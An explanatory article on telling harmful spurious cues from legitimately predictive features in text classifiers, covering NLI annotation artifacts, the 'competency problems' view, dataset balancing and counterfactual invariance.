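# Distinguishing harmful spurious features from legitimately predictive ones in text classification

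## Text classifiers and the cues they pick up

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Developers rarely write its rules by hand. Instead, they collect correctly labeled texts, and a learning procedure finds which properties of the texts go with which label. Researchers call these properties features. A feature can be a single word, or something more abstract like the share of words that two sentences have in common. Some features seem obviously relevant, while others look like accidents of the data. Researchers call the second kind "spurious", meaning that the feature predicts the label but someone judges that a model should not rely on it. Researchers disagree about which features count as spurious, partly because the term has also been applied to features that every reader needs.

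### From labelled examples to a classifier

The simplest kind of classifier counts words. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes one that multiplies each word's count by a weight, adds the results to get a score s, and converts s to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labelled examples. When Wang and Culotta trained this classifier on sentences from film reviews, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" rightly received large positive weights, but so did "animated" and "spielberg". The surname of Steven Seagal, an actor in martial-arts films, received a more negative weight than "failure".

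Most classifiers in the research described here start from a pretrained language model. BERT, a widely used one, learns a good deal about English by filling in blanked-out words in a very large amount of ordinary text, before it is trained on any labels. Developers then fine-tune it on labelled examples. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) follow the standard method. They add one small layer on top of BERT that converts its internal representation of a text into a probability for each label, then train the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one example, that loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3.

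The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so a model that assigns 0.9 because of "masterpiece" gets the same loss as one that assigns 0.9 because of "Spielberg". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that if a shortcut works on most of the training examples, there is little pressure to learn anything harder.

### Three tasks and their datasets

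Sentiment classification means labelling a text as positive or negative. For example, a review that ends "I wanted my money back" is negative. The standard dataset is IMDB, 50,000 film reviews that Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) took from the Internet Movie Database for *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*. The labels come from the reviewers' own scores, not from annotators reading the text. Reviews with a score of 4 or less out of 10 are negative, those with 7 or more are positive, and those in between were left out. Half the reviews are positive, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The best models now exceed 96%, according to the survey *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* (2026).

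A toxicity classifier predicts whether a comment is rude or abusive enough to drive people out of a discussion. If it has learned to associate exclamation marks with abuse, it may flag both "Shut up!", which is toxic, and "yo! that's sick", which is not. Wang and Culotta mention a more worrying cue, the names of certain ethnic groups. These names can correlate with the toxic label because people harass those groups, and a classifier may then flag harmless comments that mention them.

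Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how two sentences relate. Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false (contradiction). Three datasets matter here:

- **SNLI** has 570,152 such pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed paid online workers a photo caption, without the photo, and had them write one hypothesis for each label.
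- **MNLI** has about 433,000 pairs. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, collected them in much the same way, but with premises from ten genres, from telephone calls to government reports.
- **HANS** is a test set by McCoy and colleagues. They generated 30,000 pairs from templates so that every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, and only half the pairs are entailments.

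### Why a good test score can mislead

The usual way to check a classifier is to hold back part of the labelled data, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the part held back. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a poor cue, because the cue is just as useful in the held-back part. If most reviews that mention Spielberg are positive in one half of a collection, most will be positive in the other half too. In Wang and Culotta's example, relying on his name leads to errors when Spielberg makes a bad film.

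Maas and colleagues examined an older collection of 2,000 film reviews. For about half the reviews in each test portion, the training portion contained a review of the same film with the same label, so a classifier could do well by learning the names of characters. When they built IMDB, they therefore used different films in the training and test sets. This deals with character names but does much less about directors and actors, who appear in many films.

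In natural language inference (NLI), the leak was harder to see and much larger. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple off-the-shelf classifier on the hypotheses alone. This ought to make the task impossible, since NLI is about the relation between a premise and a hypothesis. The classifier labeled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly. On MNLI, it scored 53.9% on genres from its training data and 52.3% on new genres. Always guessing the most common label would have scored about 34% on SNLI and 35% on MNLI.

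The small drop on new genres suggests that the clues came less from what the texts were about than from the habits of the hypothesis writers, who had similar instructions throughout. A worker who needs a false sentence quickly can add a "not", or say that somebody is sleeping, which rules out nearly anything a person might be doing in a photo. To write a sentence that might be true, the worker can add a purpose. The example with the dogs comes from the SNLI instructions, and Gururangan and colleagues suspect that it primed the workers, since "outdoors" and "animal" were among the words most typical of entailment.

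Gururangan and colleagues then split the test sets into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that researchers had overestimated the field's progress. Some of the gap between the two scores would probably exist even if the model didn't rely on spurious cues, since the pairs that one classifier gets wrong may simply be difficult. Researchers have since argued over how much a hypothesis-only score proves. Gururangan and colleagues also noted that the skew is in the mix of examples and that no individual example is wrong.

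The problem remains when language models replace the workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three language models the instructions that the SNLI workers had received. BERT-based classifiers given only the hypotheses then reached 86% to 96% accuracy on the resulting data, compared with 72% on the human-written data. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions.

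The HANS test set deliberately breaks the link between cue and label. McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, and all four did well on the MNLI test set. On the HANS pairs where shared words suggest the wrong label, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for random guessing. BERT misclassified every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge".

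### Four suspect cues

Researchers have described each of these cues as spurious, or as an artifact, meaning a by-product of how someone assembled the data.

| Cue | Example | Label it goes with |
|---|---|---|
| "Spielberg" in a review | "Spielberg's new film is brilliant." | positive |
| "not" in an NLI hypothesis | Premise: "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time." Hypothesis: "The differential will not grow." | contradiction |
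| High word overlap | Premise: "The judge was paid by the actor." Hypothesis: "The actor paid the judge." | entailment |
| "8/10" in a review | "Like it. Rating 8/10." | positive |

Would a careful human reader use them?

If a film review contains the words "brilliant" and "Spielberg", replacing "Spielberg" with another director's name leaves the review just as favourable. Someone who could see only the name might reasonably guess that the review is favourable, but a reader who can see "brilliant" doesn't need the name to tell.

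The word "not", by contrast, is a cue that even an ideal reader has to use, as Joshi, Pan and He (2022) observe when they compare these same two cues in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* Without "not", the hypothesis becomes a claim that the differential will grow, which no longer contradicts the premise. The ideal reader does better than a bad classifier by also considering the rest of the text. For example, "The shop is not open" contains "not" but follows from "The shop is closed".

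Readers also use word overlap, though they would hardly call it that. To see that a premise entails "The actor paid the judge", a reader has to notice that both sentences concern the same two people and the same payment. Changing the hypothesis to "The teacher paid the judge" removes the entailment. But a reader also keeps track of who paid whom, which the amount of overlap doesn't capture. In the existing data, ignoring this causes few errors. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI consist entirely of words from the premise, against 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, a classifier that labels every such hypothesis "entailment" will be right about 96% of the time, but the same rule is right only half the time on HANS.

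A reader judging a review's sentiment would certainly look at a rating such as "8/10", which is the reviewer's own verdict. Reviewers' scores are also the source of the labels. *Thumbs up?* (Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan, 2002) labelled its reviews by automatically extracting each reviewer's star or number rating. Pezeshkpour and colleagues nevertheless treat the number as an artifact if the task is to infer sentiment from free text, presumably text that does not state the answer outright. Their objection to the cue depends on defining the task that way.

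Pezeshkpour and colleagues took 100 reviews that contained a rating. Deleting the rating changed the classifier's prediction for 9% of them, so the wording was usually enough by itself. Subtracting the rating from 10, so that a 9 became a 1, changed the prediction for 34%. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, give an example from a classifier with 95.9% accuracy on IMDB. It classified a warm review ending in "7/10" as positive, but classified the same review as negative when only the rating was changed to "4/10". People seem to treat the number as one sign among several. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired workers to reverse the sentiment of reviews without needless changes. One worker changed 3 stars to 8, but also changed the "worst"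 scene in a sports movie to the "wildest". A careful reader who saw the warm review with "4/10" at the end would probably suspect a typo, or at least reread it.

So the answers for the four cues are no, yes, yes but not by itself, and it depends on the task. General advice to make models ignore spurious features would apply to all four alike, and would be wrong for at least two of them.

### Correlation, intervention, counterfactual, confounder

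Arguments about these cues use four terms from the study of cause and effect. A correlation is a pattern in a collection of texts as found. For example, reviews that mention Spielberg are positive more often than reviews in general, but the correlation does not explain why.

An intervention is a deliberate change to the cue that leaves everything else as it was, such as swapping one director's name for another or editing "7/10" into "4/10". It may affect the classifier's prediction, the true label, or both, and it is important to distinguish these effects. Changing "Spielberg" does not affect the true label, so if the prediction changes, something is wrong with the classifier. Deleting "not" from the sentence about the differential does change the true label, so the prediction should change too.

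With a counterfactual, we take one text whose label we already know and ask what the label would have been if the cue had been different. The workers who rewrote reviews for Kaushik and colleagues were in effect writing out counterfactuals in full. The rewritten reviews were also harder to classify. A small neural network trained on ordinary IMDB reviews scored 79.3% on other ordinary reviews but 55.7% on the rewritten ones, while BERT's score fell less.

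A confounder is a common cause of the cue and the label, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. For "Spielberg", the confounder is the film, which determines whose name appears in the review and strongly influences whether the reviewer liked it. In NLI data, the instruction to write a false sentence is a confounder because it fixed the label and led workers to use "not". But "not" also changes what a sentence means. Joshi and colleagues stress that a cue can have both a confounder and a genuine effect on the label, so finding a confounder does not rule out a genuine effect.

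"8/10" does not fit this scheme as well. The reviewer's opinion of the film is a confounder because it influences both the number in the text and the score that determined the label. But it also influences the use of the word "brilliant", and deleting that word from a published review would not change what the reviewer thought. If the label stands for the reviewer's opinion, the adjective and the number are both evidence of it, and a reader who wanted to know that opinion would use both. If the label stands for what the text expresses, editing either one can change the label.

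## The view that every single-word correlation is spurious

A careful reader would treat "Spielberg", "not", word overlap and "8/10" in four different ways. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) instead argues that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. This rule covers "Spielberg" and "not", but also "amazing" in a film review, which few people would consider a flaw in the data. The rule is attractive because a program can find the correlated words by counting, so nobody has to judge them case by case.

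### From meaning to probability

Gardner and colleagues start from the premise, which they consider uncontroversial, that understanding a sentence requires putting many pieces together, and that each piece alone reveals little about the whole. "Amazing", for example, can appear in "not amazing", in a sarcastic remark, or in praise of the popcorn. They infer that knowing only that a word occurs should leave every label equally likely, so if a word does predict the label in some dataset, the dataset contains an artifact. On this view, a model that uses the word has learned something about how people wrote or chose the texts, and nothing about how words combine.

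Formally, a text is a list of zeros and ones, where x_i = 1 means that the text contains word i, and the label y is 0 or 1. A competency problem is a task in which p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every i. With three labels, as in NLI, the probability of each label is 1/3 instead. Later work calls this requirement "uninformative input features". Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that words will correlate with labels in all but very rare circumstances.

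The weak step in this argument is the one from meaning to probability. Suppose a review makes three remarks, each favourable or unfavourable, and counts as positive if at least two are favourable. No single remark determines the label, so the label depends on a combination of remarks. But if all eight patterns are equally common, a review whose first remark is favourable will be positive three times out of four. Reducing that to half would require collecting extra reviews in which the first remark is favourable and the other two are not. Equal probabilities for the two labels are therefore an additional requirement on which texts are collected, and do not follow from how language works.

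The demand that no single word should predict the label is easier to accept for NLI. It would be odd if the word "cat" in one of the two sentences helped much to predict how they relate. But even in NLI, Joshi and colleagues reject the demand in the case of words like "not", because the label does depend on them.

### How a slight habit becomes an artifact

Gardner and colleagues model the habits of writers and collectors as rejection sampling. Imagine someone drawing reviews from an ideal source in which "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative reviews. Whenever a negative review with "amazing" comes up, the collector discards it with probability r and draws again. Take 200 reviews with the word, 100 of each label. All the positive ones stay, along with 100(1 − r) of the negative ones, so the share of positive reviews is

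p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The share is 0.5 when r = 0, 0.67 when r = 0.5, and 0.91 when r = 0.9. The replacement draws follow the same rule, so they leave the share unchanged. The word's frequency doesn't affect the share either. If f is its frequency in the ideal source, a collected text is positive and contains the word with probability f/(2 − fr), and contains the word with either label with probability (2f − fr)/(2 − fr). Dividing the first probability by the second cancels f and again gives 1/(2 − r).

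Nobody writes reviews this way, and the model is only meant to approximate the outcome of many different habits. The formula contains r but not the size of the dataset, so collecting more texts by the same process will not remove the bias and will only make it easier to detect.

The test for an artifact compares the observed share p̂ of a label, among the n texts that contain the word, with the 0.5 expected in a competency problem:

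z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25/n).

Solving for p̂ gives z/(2√n) + 1/2, the share at which a word counts as an artifact. The table lists this share for z = 3, a fairly strict cut-off, along with the discard rate r that would produce it.

| Texts containing the word | Share that counts as an artifact | Discard rate that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.547 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.515 | 0.06 |
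| 100,000 | 0.505 | 0.02 |

In a large enough dataset, almost any common word will fail the test. But the test only shows that a skew is real, not that it is large. A classifier that guessed "positive" whenever it saw a word with a share of 0.515 would be right 51.5% of the time on those texts, so the word would be of little use as a shortcut. Whether such weak correlations matter depends on how models use them.

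### Faint correlations in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues ran the test on all of the roughly 28,000 distinct words in SNLI, using a stricter threshold to account for the number of tests. They found far more artifacts than earlier researchers, who had ranked words by how strongly each predicted a label and so missed common words with a slight skew. The two most significant words for "neutral" were "for" and "to", which fits the habit of writing a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose to the scene.

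They then tried to measure whether models learn these correlations. They used two variants of BERT, ALBERT fine-tuned on SNLI and RoBERTa fine-tuned on RTE, an entailment dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI. For each label, they picked the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. They gave the model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability it assigned to the label. On SNLI, the average was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points.

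They acknowledge that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence. They chose these inputs because swapping words in real sentences would mostly have produced nonsense. An empty premise also has no right answer, so a model that leans towards contradiction when given only "nobody" hasn't made a mistake. The shifts are decent evidence that the models learned the correlations, but not of how often this causes errors on real sentence pairs.

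Gardner and colleagues cite SNLI examples that other researchers had classed as ambiguous as indirect evidence for their view. They found far fewer artifacts in these examples than in a random sample of the same size, and models trained on them generalise better than models trained on the full set. However, the ambiguous examples presumably differ from the rest in other ways too, such as being harder.

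### The trouble with "amazing"

Gardner and colleagues accept that a film review containing "amazing" is more likely than not to be positive. They write that using this correlation helps a system classify real reviews accurately, but that the word is "a red herring" if the goal is a machine that understands how people express sentiment. This is a large concession because it makes "spurious" depend on the purpose, and using the word is fine for the purpose most developers have. The rule that every single-word correlation is spurious works better as advice to people who write tests. A teacher who wants to know whether pupils can multiply will similarly avoid problems they have memorised, even though memorising them isn't a defect.

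They make a smaller concession in a footnote about another experiment, which looked at whether a phrase belongs with the verb, as in "ate spaghetti with forks", or with the noun, as in "ate spaghetti with meatballs". The combination of "have" and "of" predicts the answer almost perfectly. Counting alone would have flagged this combination, but they do not count it as an artifact, because in modern English "of" hardly ever attaches to "have". So a simple feature can predict a label for a good reason, here the grammar of the language, but recognising that reason requires knowing the language.

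Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, reject the rule for sentiment altogether. They argue that sentiment words correlate with the label because those words are what the task measures. They also had a language model rewrite reviews to remove a given sentiment word while keeping the label the same, then checked whether BERT became less confident. None of the five words they could test on SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, had a significant effect, and neither did any of the eight on IMDB. The experiment is weaker support than the argument, because the natural way to keep the label the same is to replace one favourable word with another. The result therefore shows only that BERT doesn't depend on any one of these words, though it may well depend on favourable words in general.

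### Balancing too little and too much

If every single-word correlation is spurious, the obvious remedy is to balance the data until no word predicts the label. Gardner and colleagues worked out that, under strong independence assumptions, small edits to existing texts would achieve this if they changed the label about half the time. They admit that real edits won't satisfy these assumptions. Edits to BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about paragraphs, came close to that rate, with a median of 43% across words, and nearly all words in the edited questions passed the test for artifacts. Edits to IMDB reviews changed the label every time, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals.

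Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, doubt that any amount of balancing is enough. They imagine a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so the set passes the test. A model could fit it by learning what the words mean, but it could also memorise the four pairs. It would then call "not very good" positive and have to guess at "good" on its own. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024), which uses single words and word pairs to predict the answers to benchmark questions, also mentions that the test is limited to individual features.

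The natural response is to balance word pairs as well. Schwartz and Stanovsky illustrate this with XOR, a function that gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. They balance the pairs by adding a marked copy of each row with the opposite answer.

| Original input | Answer | Added input | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 | * 0 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 | 1 | * 0 1 | 0 |
| 1 0 | 1 | * 1 0 | 0 |
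| 1 1 | 0 | * 1 1 | 1 |

Each pair now has each answer half the time, so a model can no longer learn XOR from the pairs. However, a model that could read the asterisk would still find a pattern in combinations of three. The general argument covers these larger combinations too. If the longest text in a dataset has n words and someone balances every combination of up to n words, even whole texts no longer predict their labels.

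This is a strong argument against balancing as a complete solution, though Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing could remove every spurious correlation and still let a model learn. They agree that it helps with some correlations. They also object, separately, that readers need default assumptions. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) add in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* that balancing data often fails to remove only the unwanted dependency.

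The two examples are consistent with the definition. In the original XOR table, neither input alone predicts the answer, but the two together determine it, which is what Gardner and colleagues mean by a competency problem. The four phrases have the same structure. A dataset with no single-word correlations can still let a model rely on shortcuts, which is also consistent with the definition.

The reasoning behind the definition is weak because it also applies to longer features. It treats "good" as suspect because some contexts reverse its meaning. But "not" can also reverse "very good", and sarcasm can reverse a whole paragraph. If the possibility of reversal makes a correlation spurious, then correlations with word pairs, triples and eventually entire texts are spurious too. Gardner and colleagues admit that the choice of what counts as a simple feature is "somewhat arbitrary". Without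 a justification for that choice, the definition is a convention about single words and doesn't explain what makes a correlation illegitimate.

### Reweighting thousands of words at once

Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), two of whom belonged to that team, tested the remedy on a large scale in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. They used only NLI and duplicate-question detection, tasks where few people would object to the rule. They left the texts unchanged and weighted the training examples so that those containing any given word would split as evenly as possible among the labels. They did this for every word that occurred at least 100 times, which in SNLI meant 3,866 words at once.

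The table shows how much a label's share among examples containing a given word or word pair differs, on average, from its share among all examples. QNLI examples are labeled by whether a sentence answers a question, and QQP consists of pairs of questions from the website Quora.

| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
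| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | not measured | not measured |

The procedure increased the skew in MNLI, which had little to begin with, and Serrano and colleagues dropped the dataset. In the other three datasets, single words became more balanced, but word pairs became less balanced.

They then trained models on the reweighted data. For the words most strongly tied to each label, they compared accuracy on test examples with the word's usual label and on examples with an unusual one. They reasoned that a model that hadn't learned the bias should do equally well on both. For RoBERTa models trained on the original SNLI, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was at most about 10⁻²³. After reweighting, it was still only about 10⁻¹⁴. Strong evidence of bias also remained on QQP, while on QNLI the evidence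 was mixed before reweighting and disappeared afterward. Pretraining cannot fully explain the bias, because smaller networks they trained from scratch were biased on all three datasets.

Serrano and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is a lack of variety. In SNLI's training set, 2,368 examples with "nobody" are contradictions and only 13 are not. To balance that word alone, each of the 13 would need roughly 360 times the weight of a contradiction, and the model would still be training on the same 13 examples. Some unusual examples may also be poor. A photo rarely shows what somebody's "favorite" thing is, so a hypothesis with that word should nearly always be neutral. Finally, a model can learn the old correlations through word pairs, which is the problem of the four phrases on a large scale. They conclude that researchers cannot treat bias purely as a problem with the data.

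The results are a little less damning than they sound. The tiny probabilities measure how strong the evidence for a gap is, not how wide the gap is. Examples with unusual labels may also be harder for any model, biased or not. And the balancing was far from complete. After reweighting, words in SNLI and QQP were still about as skewed as words in QNLI had been originally. The study shows that the balance achievable by reweighting is not enough, but it doesn't show what perfect balance would do.

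### Balancing with new texts

Generating new texts can add variety to a dataset, which reweighting existing examples cannot do. In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write NLI examples and filtered them with the test from *Competency Problems*. They applied the test to words, word pairs, and features such as sentence length and word overlap. At first the filter removed about 85% of the examples written in the style of SNLI, so they retrained the language model to avoid the flagged features. BERT, trained on the filtered mix of old and new examples, improved from 80.3% to 82.8% on the hard part of the SNLI test set but fell from 90.5% to 88.1% on the full test set. Some loss is to be expected, since models can use the correlations that the filter removes to score well on the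 full test set. More encouragingly, the model still had plenty to learn from even though the filter covered word pairs.

Without such a filter, machine-written data can be worse than human-written data. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, built classifiers that used only ten words from the hypothesis vocabulary. These classifiers were more than 60% accurate on NLI data from three language models. On the human-written SNLI, the same kind of classifier was barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label.

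Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, kept each hypothesis and had a language model edit the premise until the label changed. Every SNLI hypothesis containing "nobody is" had been a contradiction, but only half were in the validation set built this way. The word pair is now exactly balanced, yet the task remains solvable because the premise still determines the label. Balancing pairs made the task in the XOR table unsolvable only because a pair was the entire input.

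Román Jaimes measured how often ELECTRA, a small model, got both the original and the edited version right. Further training on such pairs raised this from 63.5% to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. When ordinary examples made up half of the further training, the model kept the whole gain and scored 88.4% on ordinary examples. Those examples bring back some of the old correlation, so perfect balance doesn't seem necessary. But the test pairs came from the same procedure as the training pairs, so some of the gain may not carry over to sentences people write.

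All these methods work only if someone can list the features to balance, which may not be possible when the signal is spread thinly over a whole text. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examines a widely used collection of real and fake news articles with three known leaks, including tags that name the source. Removing all three lowered a simple classifier's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and misses, by only 1.21 points from a near-perfect score. The classifier did about as well with a small vocabulary as with one 35 times larger, so the remaining signal looks like a general difference in style between the real and fake articles.

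Other researchers have instead changed the training method or the purpose of the data. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) describes training that gives less weight to examples with strong artifacts. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, amplify the biases in the training data rather than balance them, and test models on examples that contradict those biases. They argue that a filtered dataset can hide whether a model can overcome bias.

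It also helps to check which correlations a model uses before trying to remove them. Ravuru and Srivastava did this for ten cues in MNLI, using the same kind of label-preserving edits as for sentiment. Nine cues affected BERT's predictions and six affected RoBERTa's. One cue, "always" or "every" in the premise together with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, raised the odds of its associated label about tenfold in the data, but their test did not show either model relying on it.

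## Spurious correlation as the absence of a causal effect

Many researchers use a different definition, which comes from the study of cause and effect: a correlation between a feature and a label is spurious if changing the feature would not change the label. By this definition, the correlation is spurious for "Spielberg" but not for "amazing" or "not".

These judgments are close to a careful reader's, but they are harder to make. They require knowing what label a text would have had with different wording, which can't be determined by counting.

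### Pizza, sushi and negation

Eisenstein uses a small grammar to compare this definition with the requirement that input features be uninformative. The grammar generates remarks such as "the pizza was delicious", each consisting of a food, a plain or negated verb, and a favourable or unfavourable adjective. Only the verb and the adjective affect the sentiment.

A parameter α sets how strongly the food correlates with the sentiment. Positive remarks about pizza and negative remarks about sushi each have probability (1 + α)/4. Negative remarks about pizza and positive remarks about sushi each have probability (1 − α)/4. With α = 0.6, these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1, so 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 80% of the remarks about pizza are positive. The food word therefore predicts a remark's sentiment, but changing "pizza" to "sushi" never changes that sentiment.

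The reverse can also happen. Let β₊ be the share of positive remarks that use a plain verb and a favourable adjective; the rest negate an unfavourable adjective. Let β₋ be the share of negative remarks that use a plain verb and an unfavourable adjective; the rest negate a favourable adjective. The following counts are for 100 positive and 100 negative remarks under two choices of β₊ and β₋.

| Wording | Label | β₊ = 0.95, β₋ = 0.7 | β₊ = β₋ = 0.5 |
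|---|---|---|---|
| "was delicious" | positive | 95 | 50 |
| "wasn't disappointing" | positive | 5 | 50 |
| "was disappointing" | negative | 70 | 50 |
| "wasn't delicious" | negative | 30 | 50 |

With β₊ = 0.95 and β₋ = 0.7, which looks more like ordinary English, only 5 of the 35 remarks with a negated verb (about 14%) are positive, compared with 95 of the 125 remarks with a favourable adjective (76%). With both numbers at 0.5, every word in the table occurs equally often with each label, so neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the label, but changing either one still flips the label of every remark. A feature can therefore affect a label without predicting it, or the reverse, so neither definition implies the other.

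The grammar also shows how much balance the counting definition requires. The food stops predicting the label when α = 0, which a collector could plausibly arrange. The verb stops predicting it when β₊ = β₋, meaning people negate equally often in praise and in complaints. The adjective stops predicting it when β₊ = 1 − β₋. If 90% of the positive remarks say "was delicious", 90% of the complaints would have to say "wasn't delicious", and hardly anyone complains that way. Eisenstein advises researchers to focus on features that count as spurious under both definitions, which here means the food.

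Neither definition explains why researchers worry about "not" but not about adjectives. In the grammar, the verb and the adjective both affect the label, and both usually predict it. A data collector could balance the verbs by setting β₊ = β₋, but could just as well balance the adjectives. Eisenstein tentatively suggests that the reason might appear when a model has to learn many tasks, because it may then be preferable for each word to directly affect only a few labels, and negation occurs in all kinds of text. That would be a reason to prefer one way of organising a model over another. The correlation between "wasn't" and complaints would still be real, and a classifier of restaurant remarks could legitimately use it if it also used the adjective.

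### Invariance as a requirement on the classifier

So far the question has been whether a change to the text would alter the true label. Developers more often check whether it alters the prediction, for example by editing "tasty Mexican food" into "tasty Indian food". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, made this kind of check precise. Let X be the text, Y the label, f the classifier, and Z some factor that should not influence the prediction, such as a film's genre. Let X(z) be the text that would have existed if Z had had the value z and all else had been the same. The classifier is counterfactually invariant to Z if

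f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

Text is too complex for anyone to list everything about it that Z might affect, so Veitch and colleagues divide it into three parts by how each relates to Z and Y, without specifying which words belong to each. In one of their examples, the classifier predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. The review's topic may affect the votes without depending on sentiment, so it belongs to the part unaffected by Z. The choice of "Great shoes!" over "Bad shoes!" may depend on sentiment without affecting the votes, so it belongs to the part that does not affect the label. Length and detail may belong to the third part, which is affected by Z and also affects the label, because an enthusiastic reviewer might write more and shoppers find detailed reviews more helpful.

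A classifier is invariant to Z exactly when it uses only the part of the text that Z does not affect. It therefore has to ignore the word "great", as intended, but also the extra detail that enthusiasm produced, even though shoppers value that detail.

### Confounding and selection

Part of the correlation between sentiment and helpfulness may be a genuine effect that runs through detail. Veitch and colleagues describe two mechanisms for the rest.

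Confounding can produce a correlation without a causal effect. People who review books may be more positive than people who review clothing, and book buyers may be quicker to vote a review helpful. Product type would then make praise and helpful votes correlate even if praise had no effect on the votes.

The other is selection, where a text's chance of entering the dataset depends on both Z and the label. Suppose a collection includes only films with at least 100 reviews. Most romantic comedies reach that number, but few horror films do unless they are excellent. The horror films in the collection will mostly be good, even if genre and quality are unrelated across all films. Gardner and colleagues modeled artifacts with rejection sampling, which is this kind of selection.

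Some correlations mix these mechanisms with real information. If Adam Sandler, a comedy actor, tends to appear in good comedies but in bad films of other genres, then his name says something about the rating once the reader knows the genre. Veitch and colleagues reserve the term "purely spurious" for the simpler case. The association between Y and Z is purely spurious if

Y ⊥ X | X_unaffected, Z,

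where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". In other words, a reader who knew Z and the part of the text that Z does not affect would learn nothing more about the label from the remaining words. Sandler's name fails this test. For everything that is not purely spurious, Veitch and colleagues leave the verdict to the analyst. They note that using genre to predict sentiment may be reasonable for some applications.

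### Conditions that ordinary data can reveal

Nobody can observe the review that someone would have written about the same film in another genre, so Veitch and colleagues worked out which patterns any invariant classifier's predictions must show in ordinary data. These patterns depend on the process that generated the texts and labels.

| How the data arose | What must hold for an invariant classifier |
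|---|---|
| The label causes the text | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y: among texts with the same label, predictions do not depend on Z |
| The text causes the label; confounding but no selection | f(X) ⊥ Z: predictions do not depend on Z overall |
| The text causes the label; selection but no confounding, and the association is purely spurious | f(X) ⊥ Z given Y |

Star ratings illustrate the case where the label causes the text, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the wording. Suppose 80% of reviews of romantic comedies are positive, but only 40% of reviews of horror films. A classifier that gets 90% of positive and 90% of negative reviews right in both genres will predict "positive" for 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the romantic comedy reviews and 42% of the horror reviews. This difference is acceptable because the genres differ in their ratings, and forcing the two percentages to match would make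 the classifier worse. It makes more sense to compare the genres separately among positive reviews, where the classifier predicts "positive" for 90% of each genre, and among negative reviews, where it does so for 10% of each.

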